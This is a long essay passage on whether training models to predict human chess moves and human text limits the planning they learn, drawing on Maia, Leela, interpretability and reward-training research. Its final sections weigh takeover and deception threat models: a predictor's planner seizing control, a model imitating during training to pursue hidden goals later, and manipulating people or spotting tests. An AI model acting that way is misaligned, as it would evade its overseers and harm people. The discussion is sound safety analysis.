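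The researchers trained a separate final layer for each chess concept, such as a threat to a particular piece. Above the lowest ratings, these layers generally did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, so they did not raise overall playing strength. The concepts describe only the current board, so whether Maia-2 stores plans several moves long in the same way remains untested.

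### Forks, pins and computation in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues looked inside Maia-3 with a transcoder, a second network that imitates some of the first network's layers using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Some respond to forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and others to pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Both kinds are most active on the squares involved. The researchers call the work preliminary and leave open how the network supports planning.

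A feature that detects forks is not evidence of search, because a fork is visible on the board. Jenner and colleagues give knight forks as an example of a tactic a network could learn to play from geometry alone. A player who recognizes a fork doesn't have to work out from scratch that the opponent can save only one of the two pieces.

The name given to a feature or an attention head can mislead. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman (2026) studied a head in the smallest Maia-3 network that had looked like a fork detector. Removing it lowered the raw score of knight forks by 2.78 on average, far more than removing any other head in its layer, but hardly affected forks by pawns. Removing it also raised the scores of poor knight moves, especially those that attack nothing. Litman concluded that the head grades knight moves in general and mostly suppresses pointless ones.

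In a later paper, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman investigated where computation happens in the medium-sized Maia-3 network. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at stated ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average layer number, weighted by these changes, gives the typical depth of the computation behind that move.

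As the stated rating rose, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and about half a layer deeper for forks by other pieces. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and for blunders, so the change isn't specific to moves that need calculation and may not mean that the network calculates further ahead when it predicts stronger players.

Checkmate puzzles give a better comparison because their solutions differ in length. Litman measured how much more the winning move shifted than the best alternative in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If a higher rating made the network calculate further, the winning moves in the longer puzzles should probably have shifted more. But a network could look further ahead without using later layers, so this is only weak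 evidence against deeper calculation.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of look-ahead in a chess network trained to predict human moves. Maia-3 would suit the tests used on Leela because it also has one token per square. But the Leela network passes information about the follow-up back to the first move around layer 12, and Maia-3 has only eight layers, so any look-ahead in Maia-3 must take fewer steps.

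### Planning in language models

In text, some of the clearest evidence of planning comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more interpretable imitation of the model with 30 million features, used it to trace how the features influenced each other, and then tested the suspected links by changing activations in the original model.

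In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed which word was likely to end the line. Making the same change at any other point in the text had no effect.

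The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model failed to plan in the others or their method missed the planning. They chose to present successful cases, and their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

Prediction training could reward this kind of planning. A poet often picks a rhyme early and writes towards it, so a model that works out the likely rhymes can better predict the words leading up to them. That would require only about as much planning as the poet did. But Anthropic also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat assistant, on more than predicting text, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage of training produced the planning.

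Training on prediction alone can produce another kind of optimization. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found that small transformers trained on simple sequences set up an objective internally, improved on it by gradient descent during a single pass, and used the result to make their predictions. This amounts to fitting a rule to the sequence so far rather than choosing among actions, but it shows that a predictor can learn to optimize even when no planner produced its training data.

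Language models can also override correct answers, as Leela does with sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were given prompts containing examples with wrong answers. The correct answer could be read from the models' middle layers, but the late layers replaced it with a false one. So a text predictor can also reproduce an error when the right answer is present inside it.

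### What the two training targets can show

The Leela network was trained to predict the moves an earlier Leela system had explored, with log loss as the measure of error. It learned to look ahead without any direct reward for winning games, so prediction training as such does not prevent a network from learning look-ahead. Leela differs from Maia in that its training moves came from a search program rather than from people.

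That fits the claim that human error limits the search a predictor learns, but it tests only the easier half, that training on a record produced by extensive search leads to some look-ahead. The other half is that training on a record produced by people, who search less, leads to less look-ahead, and nobody has measured look-ahead in Maia. Leela and Maia-3 also differ in size and number of layers, so even a clear difference in look-ahead between them would not isolate the effect of human error.

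The Leela results also suggest that the network can limit look-ahead before the training data does. According to Monroe and colleagues, generating training games this way typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position. Yet the look-ahead Cruz found in the Leela network faded around the seventh ply. Expert human players average about five plies and go further in forced lines like those in the puzzles. If one pass through a network of this size can't look much further than seven plies, training on games between strong players might teach it nearly as much look-ahead as it can learn. This is speculative, because finding a move in a network's activations differs from measuring how deeply a person plans.

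A test on Maia-3 could also vary the stated rating while keeping the position fixed. If information about the follow-up mattered at 2500 but not at 1100, the network would be adjusting how far it looks ahead to the stated rating. If probes could find the follow-up equally well at both ratings, the network would be looking ahead in both cases but giving the result less weight when predicting the weaker player. The second outcome is plausible because Maia-2's information about threats barely changes with the stated rating. A network trained only on games between weak players might show neither pattern, because none of its training data would have come from players who often saw the follow-up.

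## Sources of pressure stronger than an error-prone individual

Some training data comes from sources other than error-prone people. Chess programs play on the same servers as people, the outcomes of experiments and events determine what many texts report, and language models now write a good share of the web. The claim that human error limits the search a predictor learns doesn't account for these sources.

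### Engines in the records of human games

Real chess databases include games played by computers and cheats. Carlson looked up every account in the Lichess data behind Matilda and found 1,127 that Lichess labels as engines and 1,777 that it had flagged for breaking its rules, which Carlson describes as marked cheaters. When titotal argued that a model of human chess would lose to Stockfish, he imagined training data without computers or cheats.

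| Players' rating | Share of unfiltered data from engine or flagged accounts |
|---|---|
| 1000–2500 | Almost none |
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% |
| 3000 and above | 76–98% |

Of the 532 accounts rated above 3000 in the original data, Carlson kept 154 that were verified as human. At that level, a network trained on the unfiltered games would learn mostly from engines, and the Leela network shows that a network can learn look-ahead from records of engine play.

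The audit relies on Lichess's flags, which miss undetected cheats, and a flagged player may have used an engine in only some games. Few games are played at these ratings, so engine moves make up a small part of the whole database. But any study that uses high-rated games without filtering out flagged players may partly measure how well a network predicts engines.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

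Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky imagined a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The author picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy even for very large numbers. A predictor reads the product first, so it can only predict the primes by factoring. Yudkowsky also imagined a list of hashes, each followed by the original text. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string, and its designers try to make it impossible to recover the text from the string.

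Ordinary writing has milder versions of this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) cites Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective story. The author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterward, but a predictor has to reason from the clues to identify the murderer before the reveal.

In all of these examples, the author's planning is a poor guide to how much calculation could improve the prediction. But a reward affects training only if the network can learn some way to obtain it. Christiano's encrypted game of rock-paper-scissors illustrated this limit, and there is now some evidence about which rewards a network can learn to obtain.

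Transformers cannot reliably factor large numbers. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to factor products of two primes. They tested a network with 12 billion parameters on 15,523 products of up to 68 bits, or about 20 digits. It led to the correct factors for only one product, and a conventional algorithm had to complete the network's partial answer. The network did about three times better than chance on the leading bits of the factors, which depend on their rough size, and close to chance on the later bits. The computation needed for a given accuracy grew exponentially with the length of the number. Conventional methods have factored an 896-bit number.

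A text predictor would do worse, since it sees few lists of large primes and has much else to learn. Such lists on the web therefore exert practically no pressure towards better calculation, however much a perfect factoring program would reduce the loss. The same is true of hashes, which Finzi and colleagues count among the data from which a predictor with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing.

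Transformers can learn to predict some random-looking sequences, though. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the last by multiplying, adding and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. The networks learned to predict generators with moduli up to 2³², or about 4 billion. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extended this to a family of generators that scramble their output further. The number of earlier outputs a network needed for 90% accuracy grew with the square root of the modulus, so quadrupling the modulus doubled the number needed.

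An experiment by Finzi and colleagues comes closer to search. It used Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells by setting each cell's next colour according to its own colour and its two neighbours'. The researchers ran the rule for four steps on random rows of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a language model to predict the final row. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards, while the predictor had to allow for every possible colouring of the hidden cells.

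The loss fell to the lowest possible value, but the training computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, h. That is what one would expect if the network tried all 2^h possible starting rows and ruled out those that conflicted with the part of the final row it had already seen. The researchers inferred this from how the training computation grew and didn't look for the procedure inside the network. If they are right, prediction training produced something like a search, even though the process that generated the data did no searching. This still isn't planning, because the network would be searching through possible facts rather than possible actions.

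The same paper describes a chess experiment that trained two networks on the same Lichess games, so the players' skill and mistakes stayed constant and only the difficulty of the prediction changed. One network read the moves of each game and then the final position. The other read the final position first, so it had to work out how the players might have got there. This second network had a higher loss but learned more, by the paper's measure. After further training on two new tasks, it solved chess puzzles about as well as the first network and was considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

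### Experiments, news and slow writing

People write about events that they couldn't have predicted. The results section of a paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day. A person may type a table of measurements without deciding any of the numbers. Yudkowsky cites Sutskever's view that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it, and those processes include chemistry and weather as well as authors.

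*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models and human experts could predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% whether or not they considered an outcome predictable.

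Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave recent models up to eight hours, a computer and web access to rank experimental conditions by their measured results. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The best average score on published experiments was 0.478. On unpublished experiments, twelve of the thirteen setups beat random ranking, so the models weren't just remembering results.

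Setting GPT-6 Astra to its maximum effort made its runs 4.8 times as long without improving its score. The models' rankings also agreed with each other more closely than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), which suggests that the models were wrong in similar ways. Their training went beyond prediction, so the results are only indirect evidence about a pure text predictor. Still, the results suggest that predicting text about experiments mainly rewards knowing more chemistry and biology. That knowledge can take a model past what the text's writers knew, but predicting such text puts little pressure on a model to search over plans.

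Slow writing is more relevant to planning. An author may spend days on a page, and readers never see the abandoned drafts. A ten-line proof can take months of failed attempts, yet training rewards a network for assigning high probability to the step that finally worked. Yudkowsky points out that a person can spend an hour writing a rap battle that the network has to predict on the fly, with a fixed number of layers for each token.

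People who work on a text for days have large inference budgets, to use the term applied to chess players. If people's search depth sets the limit, the relevant depth is what they reach after days of work, which can be far greater than what they manage in conversation. The chess evidence is consistent with this, since Jacob and colleagues found that adding search improved predictions more in slower games.

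The network has the finished text up to the current word, which often reveals much of the author's plan, and it makes a new pass for every token. But a single pass probably can't reproduce months of work on a proof, so part of this reward may be as unreachable as the large factorizations. A network can learn to choose a rhyme before writing the line, judging by the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

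### Text written by language models

The premise that people wrote the record is also becoming less true each year. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. Using AI detectors and correcting for the detectors' errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

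| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most central sites, by links from other sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |

These are shares of pages, and a page counts even if a model only edited it. Developers also filter web text before training on it. The share of AI-written tokens in a training set could therefore be quite different, and is probably lower if the filters favour well-connected sites.

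Training on AI-written text doesn't necessarily reward more search than training on human text. If a weaker, older model wrote a page one token at a time, predicting that page well takes no more computation than the older model used. Much of the growth in AI-written text comes from small sites that few others link to, and their pages are unlikely to contain much careful planning. But some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often only the answer reaches the web. Predicting it is then like predicting a person's revised prose, because the work behind the text is missing. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the web's AI-written text was produced this way.

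### How the rewards add up

Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so the reward for learning to search is the share of text where search helps, multiplied by the loss it saves there. If search saves 0.5 nats per token on 1% of tokens, the average loss falls by

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

A saving of 0.5 nats is generous. Stockfish's scores saved about 0.11 nats per move when Carlson used them to predict the moves of players rated above 3000.

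The network also has limited capacity, so search competes for space with everything else it could learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) compares training to packing a knapsack. A well-trained network uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most, and it doesn't learn things that reduce the loss too little for the capacity they need.

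To test this, they mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. A network with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mixture or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. Longer training hardly helped, and at a share of 20%, the network reproduced almost nothing from the biographies even after being trained on each one about 3,000 times. The researchers found a similar threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect isn't confined to facts.

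Larger networks can afford to learn rarer things. If the loss on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α), where M is the network's capacity, then the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning follows

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The exponent α + 1 was about 1.15 in the experiments with biographies, so a network ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

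Search has an advantage over biographies in competing for a network's capacity, because the network can reuse the same search machinery in many positions, proofs or plots, while a biography helps with predictions about one person. Suppose this machinery takes up 1% of the network's capacity, and that unlimited capacity would lower the loss on ordinary text by another 0.3 nats. Gu and colleagues measured α on web text at 0.283, so using the same 1% for ordinary text would lower the loss by about 0.283 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.00085 nats. Search has to lower the loss by more than that to be the better use of the capacity.

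| Where search helps | Share of tokens | Saving within reach (nats per token) | Average saving (nats) | Worth the capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully planned text | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Carefully planned text, if rarer | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | No |
| Everyday text with a little planning | 50% | 0.005 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Factorizations of large numbers | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | No |

In a network ten times as large, the same search machinery would take up only 0.1% of the capacity. Using that capacity for ordinary text instead would also improve predictions less, because the larger network already predicts ordinary text better. Search would then be worth learning if it reduced the loss by more than about 0.00004 nats, and its benefit on even the rarer planned text is well above that. So finding no sign of search in a small network trained on human text is only weak evidence that a large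 one would lack it.

The way the invented numbers combine matters more than their values. Everyday text that rewards a little planning can contribute as much pressure as rare text that rewards a lot, though it would favor a shallower search. The calculation also assumes that training can find a search procedure at all. It might not, because gradient descent works by small improvements, and half of a search procedure may not reduce the loss.

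### Knowing who is writing

Most authors in a large record plan little, and their text dilutes the reward for search, but some reward remains if the network can infer from the context who is writing. The middle column below repeats the earlier figures for chess positions where a move that seems to win a pawn may be a trap. Those figures are for a network that had no information about the individual player. The last column shows the reduction if the network can identify which players see the trap.

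| Players who see the trap | Reduction in loss, players unknown (nats) | Reduction in loss, players known (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

When only 2% of players see the trap, training rewards a model about 50 times as much for finding it if the model can identify those players. The reward then shrinks in proportion to the share of strong players, instead of with the square of that share. Networks can often infer who the strong players are. Karvonen's model could distinguish them from weak ones by their moves alone, and text offers many more clues, such as the website, the vocabulary and the quality of the argument so far.

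Weak authors would discourage a network from learning to search only if it applied the search results to every author. In experiments with Maia, search was applied this way, and too much of it made the predictions of human chess moves worse at every rating. A network that can identify weak authors can search and then disregard the result when predicting their text.

### Reward training after prediction

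Prediction is only the first stage of training for current language models. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay wrote that by 2024 it was an academic question what a model trained only to predict human text could do. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A wrong answer receives no reward, even if most people would have given it.

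The training target therefore no longer depends on human error. Human error could still matter by shaping the model that this training starts from, because the training can only reinforce attempts the model makes. Researchers disagree about whether the training adds abilities or draws out those the model already learned from prediction.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained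 version when each had 128 attempts.

A hypothetical pair of problems shows how this can happen. A model solves the first problem in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reward training raises the first figure to 50% but lowers the second to 0.01% because the model has largely abandoned the approach that worked on that problem. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 25%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 93%, while the trained model's is only about 50%.

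Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but did not give them new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the methods then in use. But Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's text, usually by training to predict it, could add new ways of reasoning.

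Critics of this conclusion first objected to the measure, pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k credits correct answers reached through bad reasoning, which a model can produce by luck over hundreds of attempts. In its tests, reward training helped at every number of attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved on one test. For 24 of the 25 such problems solved by the original model, at least one solution used correct reasoning. That was a small sample from an easy test, so the disagreement remains.

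*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that an average score can hide new abilities. Continued training on problems a model can already solve makes its answers less varied, which lowers its score when it is allowed many attempts, even if it is also learning something new. In the paper's experiments, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This is stronger evidence for new abilities than the average score is against them, though the original model might have solved those problems with more attempts.

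Studies of what changes inside the models also conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were nearly inactive early in reward training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward training changed which outputs a model was more likely to produce, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true because the studies examined different parts of the computation.

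Much of the conflict may come from differences in what the models could do beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two simple operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly but never practised combining them. None solved any of the test problems, which required sequences of two to four operations, in 64 attempts each. Reward training then did not improve two of the models. The third model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 0% to 48%, and Qu found that it had stumbled on correct solutions to 6 out of 2,000 training problems.

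Showing the models 100 worked combinations before the reward training made a large difference. One of the models that had failed to improve now started at 6% and reached 45%. The share of problems it solved within 64 attempts also rose from 18% to 48%, so reward training did more than make its existing successes more frequent. These are small models on an artificial task, but the result shows why the starting point matters, since reward training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle on the hardest problems and tries to overcome it by controlling the order of the training problems.

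*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward can help create abilities when developers combine it with search, interaction with an environment or new information, because these change which solutions the model can reach. Leela supports this, since it went from random moves to superhuman chess with the help of search. It learned from no human games, so it had no human ability to draw out. A language model starts with much more ability than Leela did, but most of its problems lack complete rules and a clear winner.

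If prediction training leaves a model with even a shallow inner planner that sometimes finds the right answer, reward training can strengthen whatever produced that answer, and human mistakes no longer limit the planner.

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, including the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. No human record contained these proofs, so the systems can't have copied them from their training data. The individual steps may well have been familiar, and combining them into something new is the ability Qu tested on a tiny scale. Developers train such systems with rewards as well as on prediction, so we can't tell from the proofs how much of the necessary search the systems learned from predicting people.

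## Whether foreseeing a mistake takes more ability than making it

If a person made a mistake after little thought, it seems that a model should be able to predict the mistake with little thought too. Yudkowsky argued that foreseeing an error can be harder than making one. Somebody who knows you well enough to tell which mistakes you will make could play you on stage, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are. His argument makes four claims:

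1. Prediction training rewards a model for knowing which mistakes a person will make.
2. Knowing this takes more ability than making the mistakes.
3. A model that plays the person convincingly may therefore have abilities that the performance hides.
4. The training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

The claim about what training rewards is correct. Whether foreseeing a mistake takes more ability than the person making it has depends on how much the model must know about the mistake.

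### The rate, the kind and the exact mistake

Suppose a child multiplies 37 by 48 and gets the right answer, 1776, 80% of the time. The child might give any of 1,000 wrong answers, but eight common slips each cause 10% of the mistakes. One slip is forgetting to carry the 5 from 7 × 8, which gives 1726.

| What the predictor knows | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Only the list of possible answers | 6.91 |
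| The right answer and how often the child errs | 1.88 |
| Also the eight common slips | 1.21 |
| The exact answer the child will give this time | 0 |

To use the error rate, a predictor needs only the correct product, which the child usually gets, and the frequency of the child's errors. To use the common slips, it has to calculate the wrong answer each one produces. It then does nine multiplications where the child does one, but none is longer than the child's. A neural network can easily do them in parallel, and the predictor doesn't have to calculate any further ahead than the child does.

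Predicting the exact answer is the only task that clearly requires a detailed model of the child, including whatever distracted the child at that moment. Doing so would lower the training loss by another 1.21 nats, but the text may not contain the necessary information.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Jan Kulveit similarly divided errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it, while foreseeing random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers. To emulate a chess player who stops searching early, a predictor would run the same short search.

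The Maia networks often predicted the exact blunder with little information about the player except a rating band, which supports Kulveit's view of systematic errors.

Yudkowsky is also right that a performance can hide ability, since the Leela network found sacrifices that it then rejected. But a convincing performance isn't evidence of hidden ability, because a model exactly as limited as the person it imitates would perform the same way.

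### Comparing prediction with being human

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. One commenter under his essay objected that this compares things of different kinds. A task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done, and "being a human" has no specified standard. Predicting text well enough to get by as a typical human is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly.

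By Yudkowsky's standard, the prediction task that shapes human brains is also harder than being a human, because the task has no upper limit. Kulveit pointed out that brains work partly to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will report. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. A friend of his worked on the data analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs particle, which took a brain able to predict the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise calls the brain's constant prediction of its next sensation a close, though inexact, analogue of next-token prediction.

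A defender of Yudkowsky read the essay more narrowly, as showing that improvement beyond human ability still lowers the loss. The critic accepted that claim and objected only to Yudkowsky's argument for it.

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest where he concludes that a harder task leads to a nonhuman way of thinking. Kulveit argued that brains and models have different limits, which could lead them to similar methods or to very different ones. The difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't determine which.

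### Where the useful thinking happens

Paul Christiano, also replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that a predictor could eventually become much smarter than a human. He asked whether, before then, a model does its most useful thinking when it solves a problem in order to predict what a human will say, or when it solves the problem by predicting what a human would say. In the second case, the model would be using reasoning steps copied from people, which lead people to correct conclusions and work equally well for the model.

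Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with the answer it reaches by predicting a person thinking step by step about what will happen. To the extent that predicting the person's steps gives better answers, the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought in 2023 that direct prediction had the advantage of using the model's large store of unspoken knowledge, but copying human steps seemed more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected AI to transform the world well before direct prediction made the copied steps unnecessary.

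This comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two sources of ability. A model that writes out its reasoning also makes many more passes through its network, and this extra computation could improve its answers even if the human steps contributed little. The models that played four in a row, for example, made little use of the deeper lines they wrote out.

Researchers also disagree about when models will go from planning as a result of copying human reasoning to planning as a way to predict what people will write. Earlier language models seemed to plan because they were copying human reasoning. It was easier to get them to solve a problem by having them continue a person's reasoning than by constructing a text that nobody could predict without solving the problem.

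One argument for an early switch is that a full description of a human brain is very long. An agent that understood how brains evolved could infer many of their features from a shorter description, so training that favours short descriptions might favour the agent. But a short description can take a long time to run, and a network has a fixed number of layers for each token. The argument's most doubtful assumption is that reasoning this well about the world requires an agent with goals.

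### Search over plans and search over explanations

Christiano's question helps separate two kinds of search a predictor might carry out. In a search over plans, the predictor compares actions by how well they serve the author's goal. In a search over explanations, it compares accounts of who the author is, what they know and want, and what will come next. In a chess game, it would use the first to find good moves and the second to work out how strong the player is and whether they are short of time.

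The writer's ability may limit a search over plans, as the early-stopping model suggests. It doesn't limit a search over explanations, because how well people plan doesn't determine how hard they are to understand. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that reads someone's entire social media history and predicts which nonsense word they will make up next. That mind has no plan to find, so the only difficulty is explaining the person.

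The reward for identifying an author is limited, though. Suppose a predictor has a perfect model of each of n possible authors, starts by treating them as equally likely, and averages their predictions. If Pᵢ(x) is the probability that author i writes the text x, the predictor's total loss on that text satisfies

$$-\log Q(x) \le -\log P_i(x) + \log n$$

For 8 billion possible authors, log n is 22.8 nats, so knowing which one wrote a 1,000-token text would reduce a predictor's average loss by at most 0.023 nats per token. Most of the difficulty must be in modeling people well, and a good model of someone who plans has to include their planning. A search over explanations may therefore include a search over plans.

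A predictor can also predict text by authors outside its training data. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect pure imitation to go beyond the ability of the people imitated. They argue that a predictor could instead be given evidence that a more capable person exists and then predict what that person would write, up to the limit of what any conceivable human could produce. However, training never checks predictions about people more capable than anyone in the training data, so a model might produce text that sounds impressive but shows no greater ability.

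The order of a text can also connect the two searches. Tom Shlomi, another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, noted that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. He argued that if training games named the winner first, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when told that its side wins.

The position from earlier, where players choose three moves 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, shows how this could work. Suppose those moves lead to wins in 70%, 40% and 50% of games. Among games that White went on to win, the proportions become 42%, 48% and 10%. The best move is now more likely, but the blunder is still the most common choice. To predict these proportions, a model has to know which moves tend to win. Choosing every move as if White went on to win would make the play stronger, though reaching superhuman strength this way would take very accurate estimates of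 rare outcomes. Shlomi's opponent titotal replied that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

The two searches could be dangerous in different ways. A search over plans could serve a goal that no author had, if a prompt or later training supplied it. A search over explanations provides knowledge of what people believe and which mistakes they are about to make, though it doesn't choose actions. With that knowledge, a planner could manipulate people more effectively or recognize when its developers were testing it. Human error might keep a model's planning weak without limiting how well it understands people.

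### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be imitating humans badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

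Nobody knows how people would behave with total control, because nobody has had it. There is even less reason to assume that an advanced imitator will imitate well in every situation. A network can predict well on average and still make serious errors in rare situations, as the chess bots' occasional blunders showed.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about might try to take control of the world. Its decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and controlling the world would help with almost any goal.

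Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest account of its situation is that they affect nothing else. Knowing a lot about Earth wouldn't change this, because a description of what happens on Earth doesn't specify what would happen if the part chose differently. This is a good answer for a search over explanations during prediction training, but it is weaker once developers train the same network to act, because its choices then have effects outside the computation that show up in later inputs.

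Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that human decisions come from a search over plans, so a competent imitator should learn something close to a planner. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the imitator may learn to act optimally instead of as a human would, because acting optimally is often the simpler idea. They reply that a predictor has to explain the whole record, in which people clearly don't act optimally.

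An invented example shows how strong this reply can be. People make many choices between two options. Half are easy, and people get 99% of them right. The other half are hard, and people get 50% right. A model that knows which choices are hard has an average loss of 0.54 bits per choice. A model that combines a perfect planner with random errors must use the overall error rate of 25.5% for every choice, so its average loss is 0.82 bits. Even if this second model takes 100 fewer bits to describe, it loses that advantage after about 360 choices.

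But this rules out only a planner that makes random errors. A strong planner combined with an estimate of what people find hard would predict the choices just as well as a human-like one, although it might use more capacity.

Cohen and Hutter's answer to another of Yudkowsky's arguments covers part of this case. A planner inside a predictor takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and beliefs about their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending emails, somebody still has to send the emails. The predictor only uses the plan as one input to its prediction of what a person will do. This protection depends on how developers use the model, and many now let language models act directly.

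Another argument, which the paper credits to Gwern Branwen, is that a model might take itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligence that seizes control, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a good prediction of the story won't contain a plan that works. Human limits make the model safer here, but this would be less reassuring if the model were predicting someone far more capable than any real author, as Hubinger and colleagues propose.

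The hardest case is a planner that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part that imitates, so training should either replace it with something that always approves or use its parameters to improve the imitation. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. An unneeded ability fades only if training uses its parameters for something else, and a planner that helped to predict people would be harder to remove.

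Even if pure imitators are safe, developers seldom deploy them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe leading language models as agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from a model that only predicts. They show that this penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour. For example, suppose that in a strange situation the predictor assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a trusted person taking a harmful action. An agent that always takes that action adds only log 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the penalised divergence, so a large enough reward would outweigh the added penalty.

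### Byrnes on imitation and the ruthless pursuit of goals

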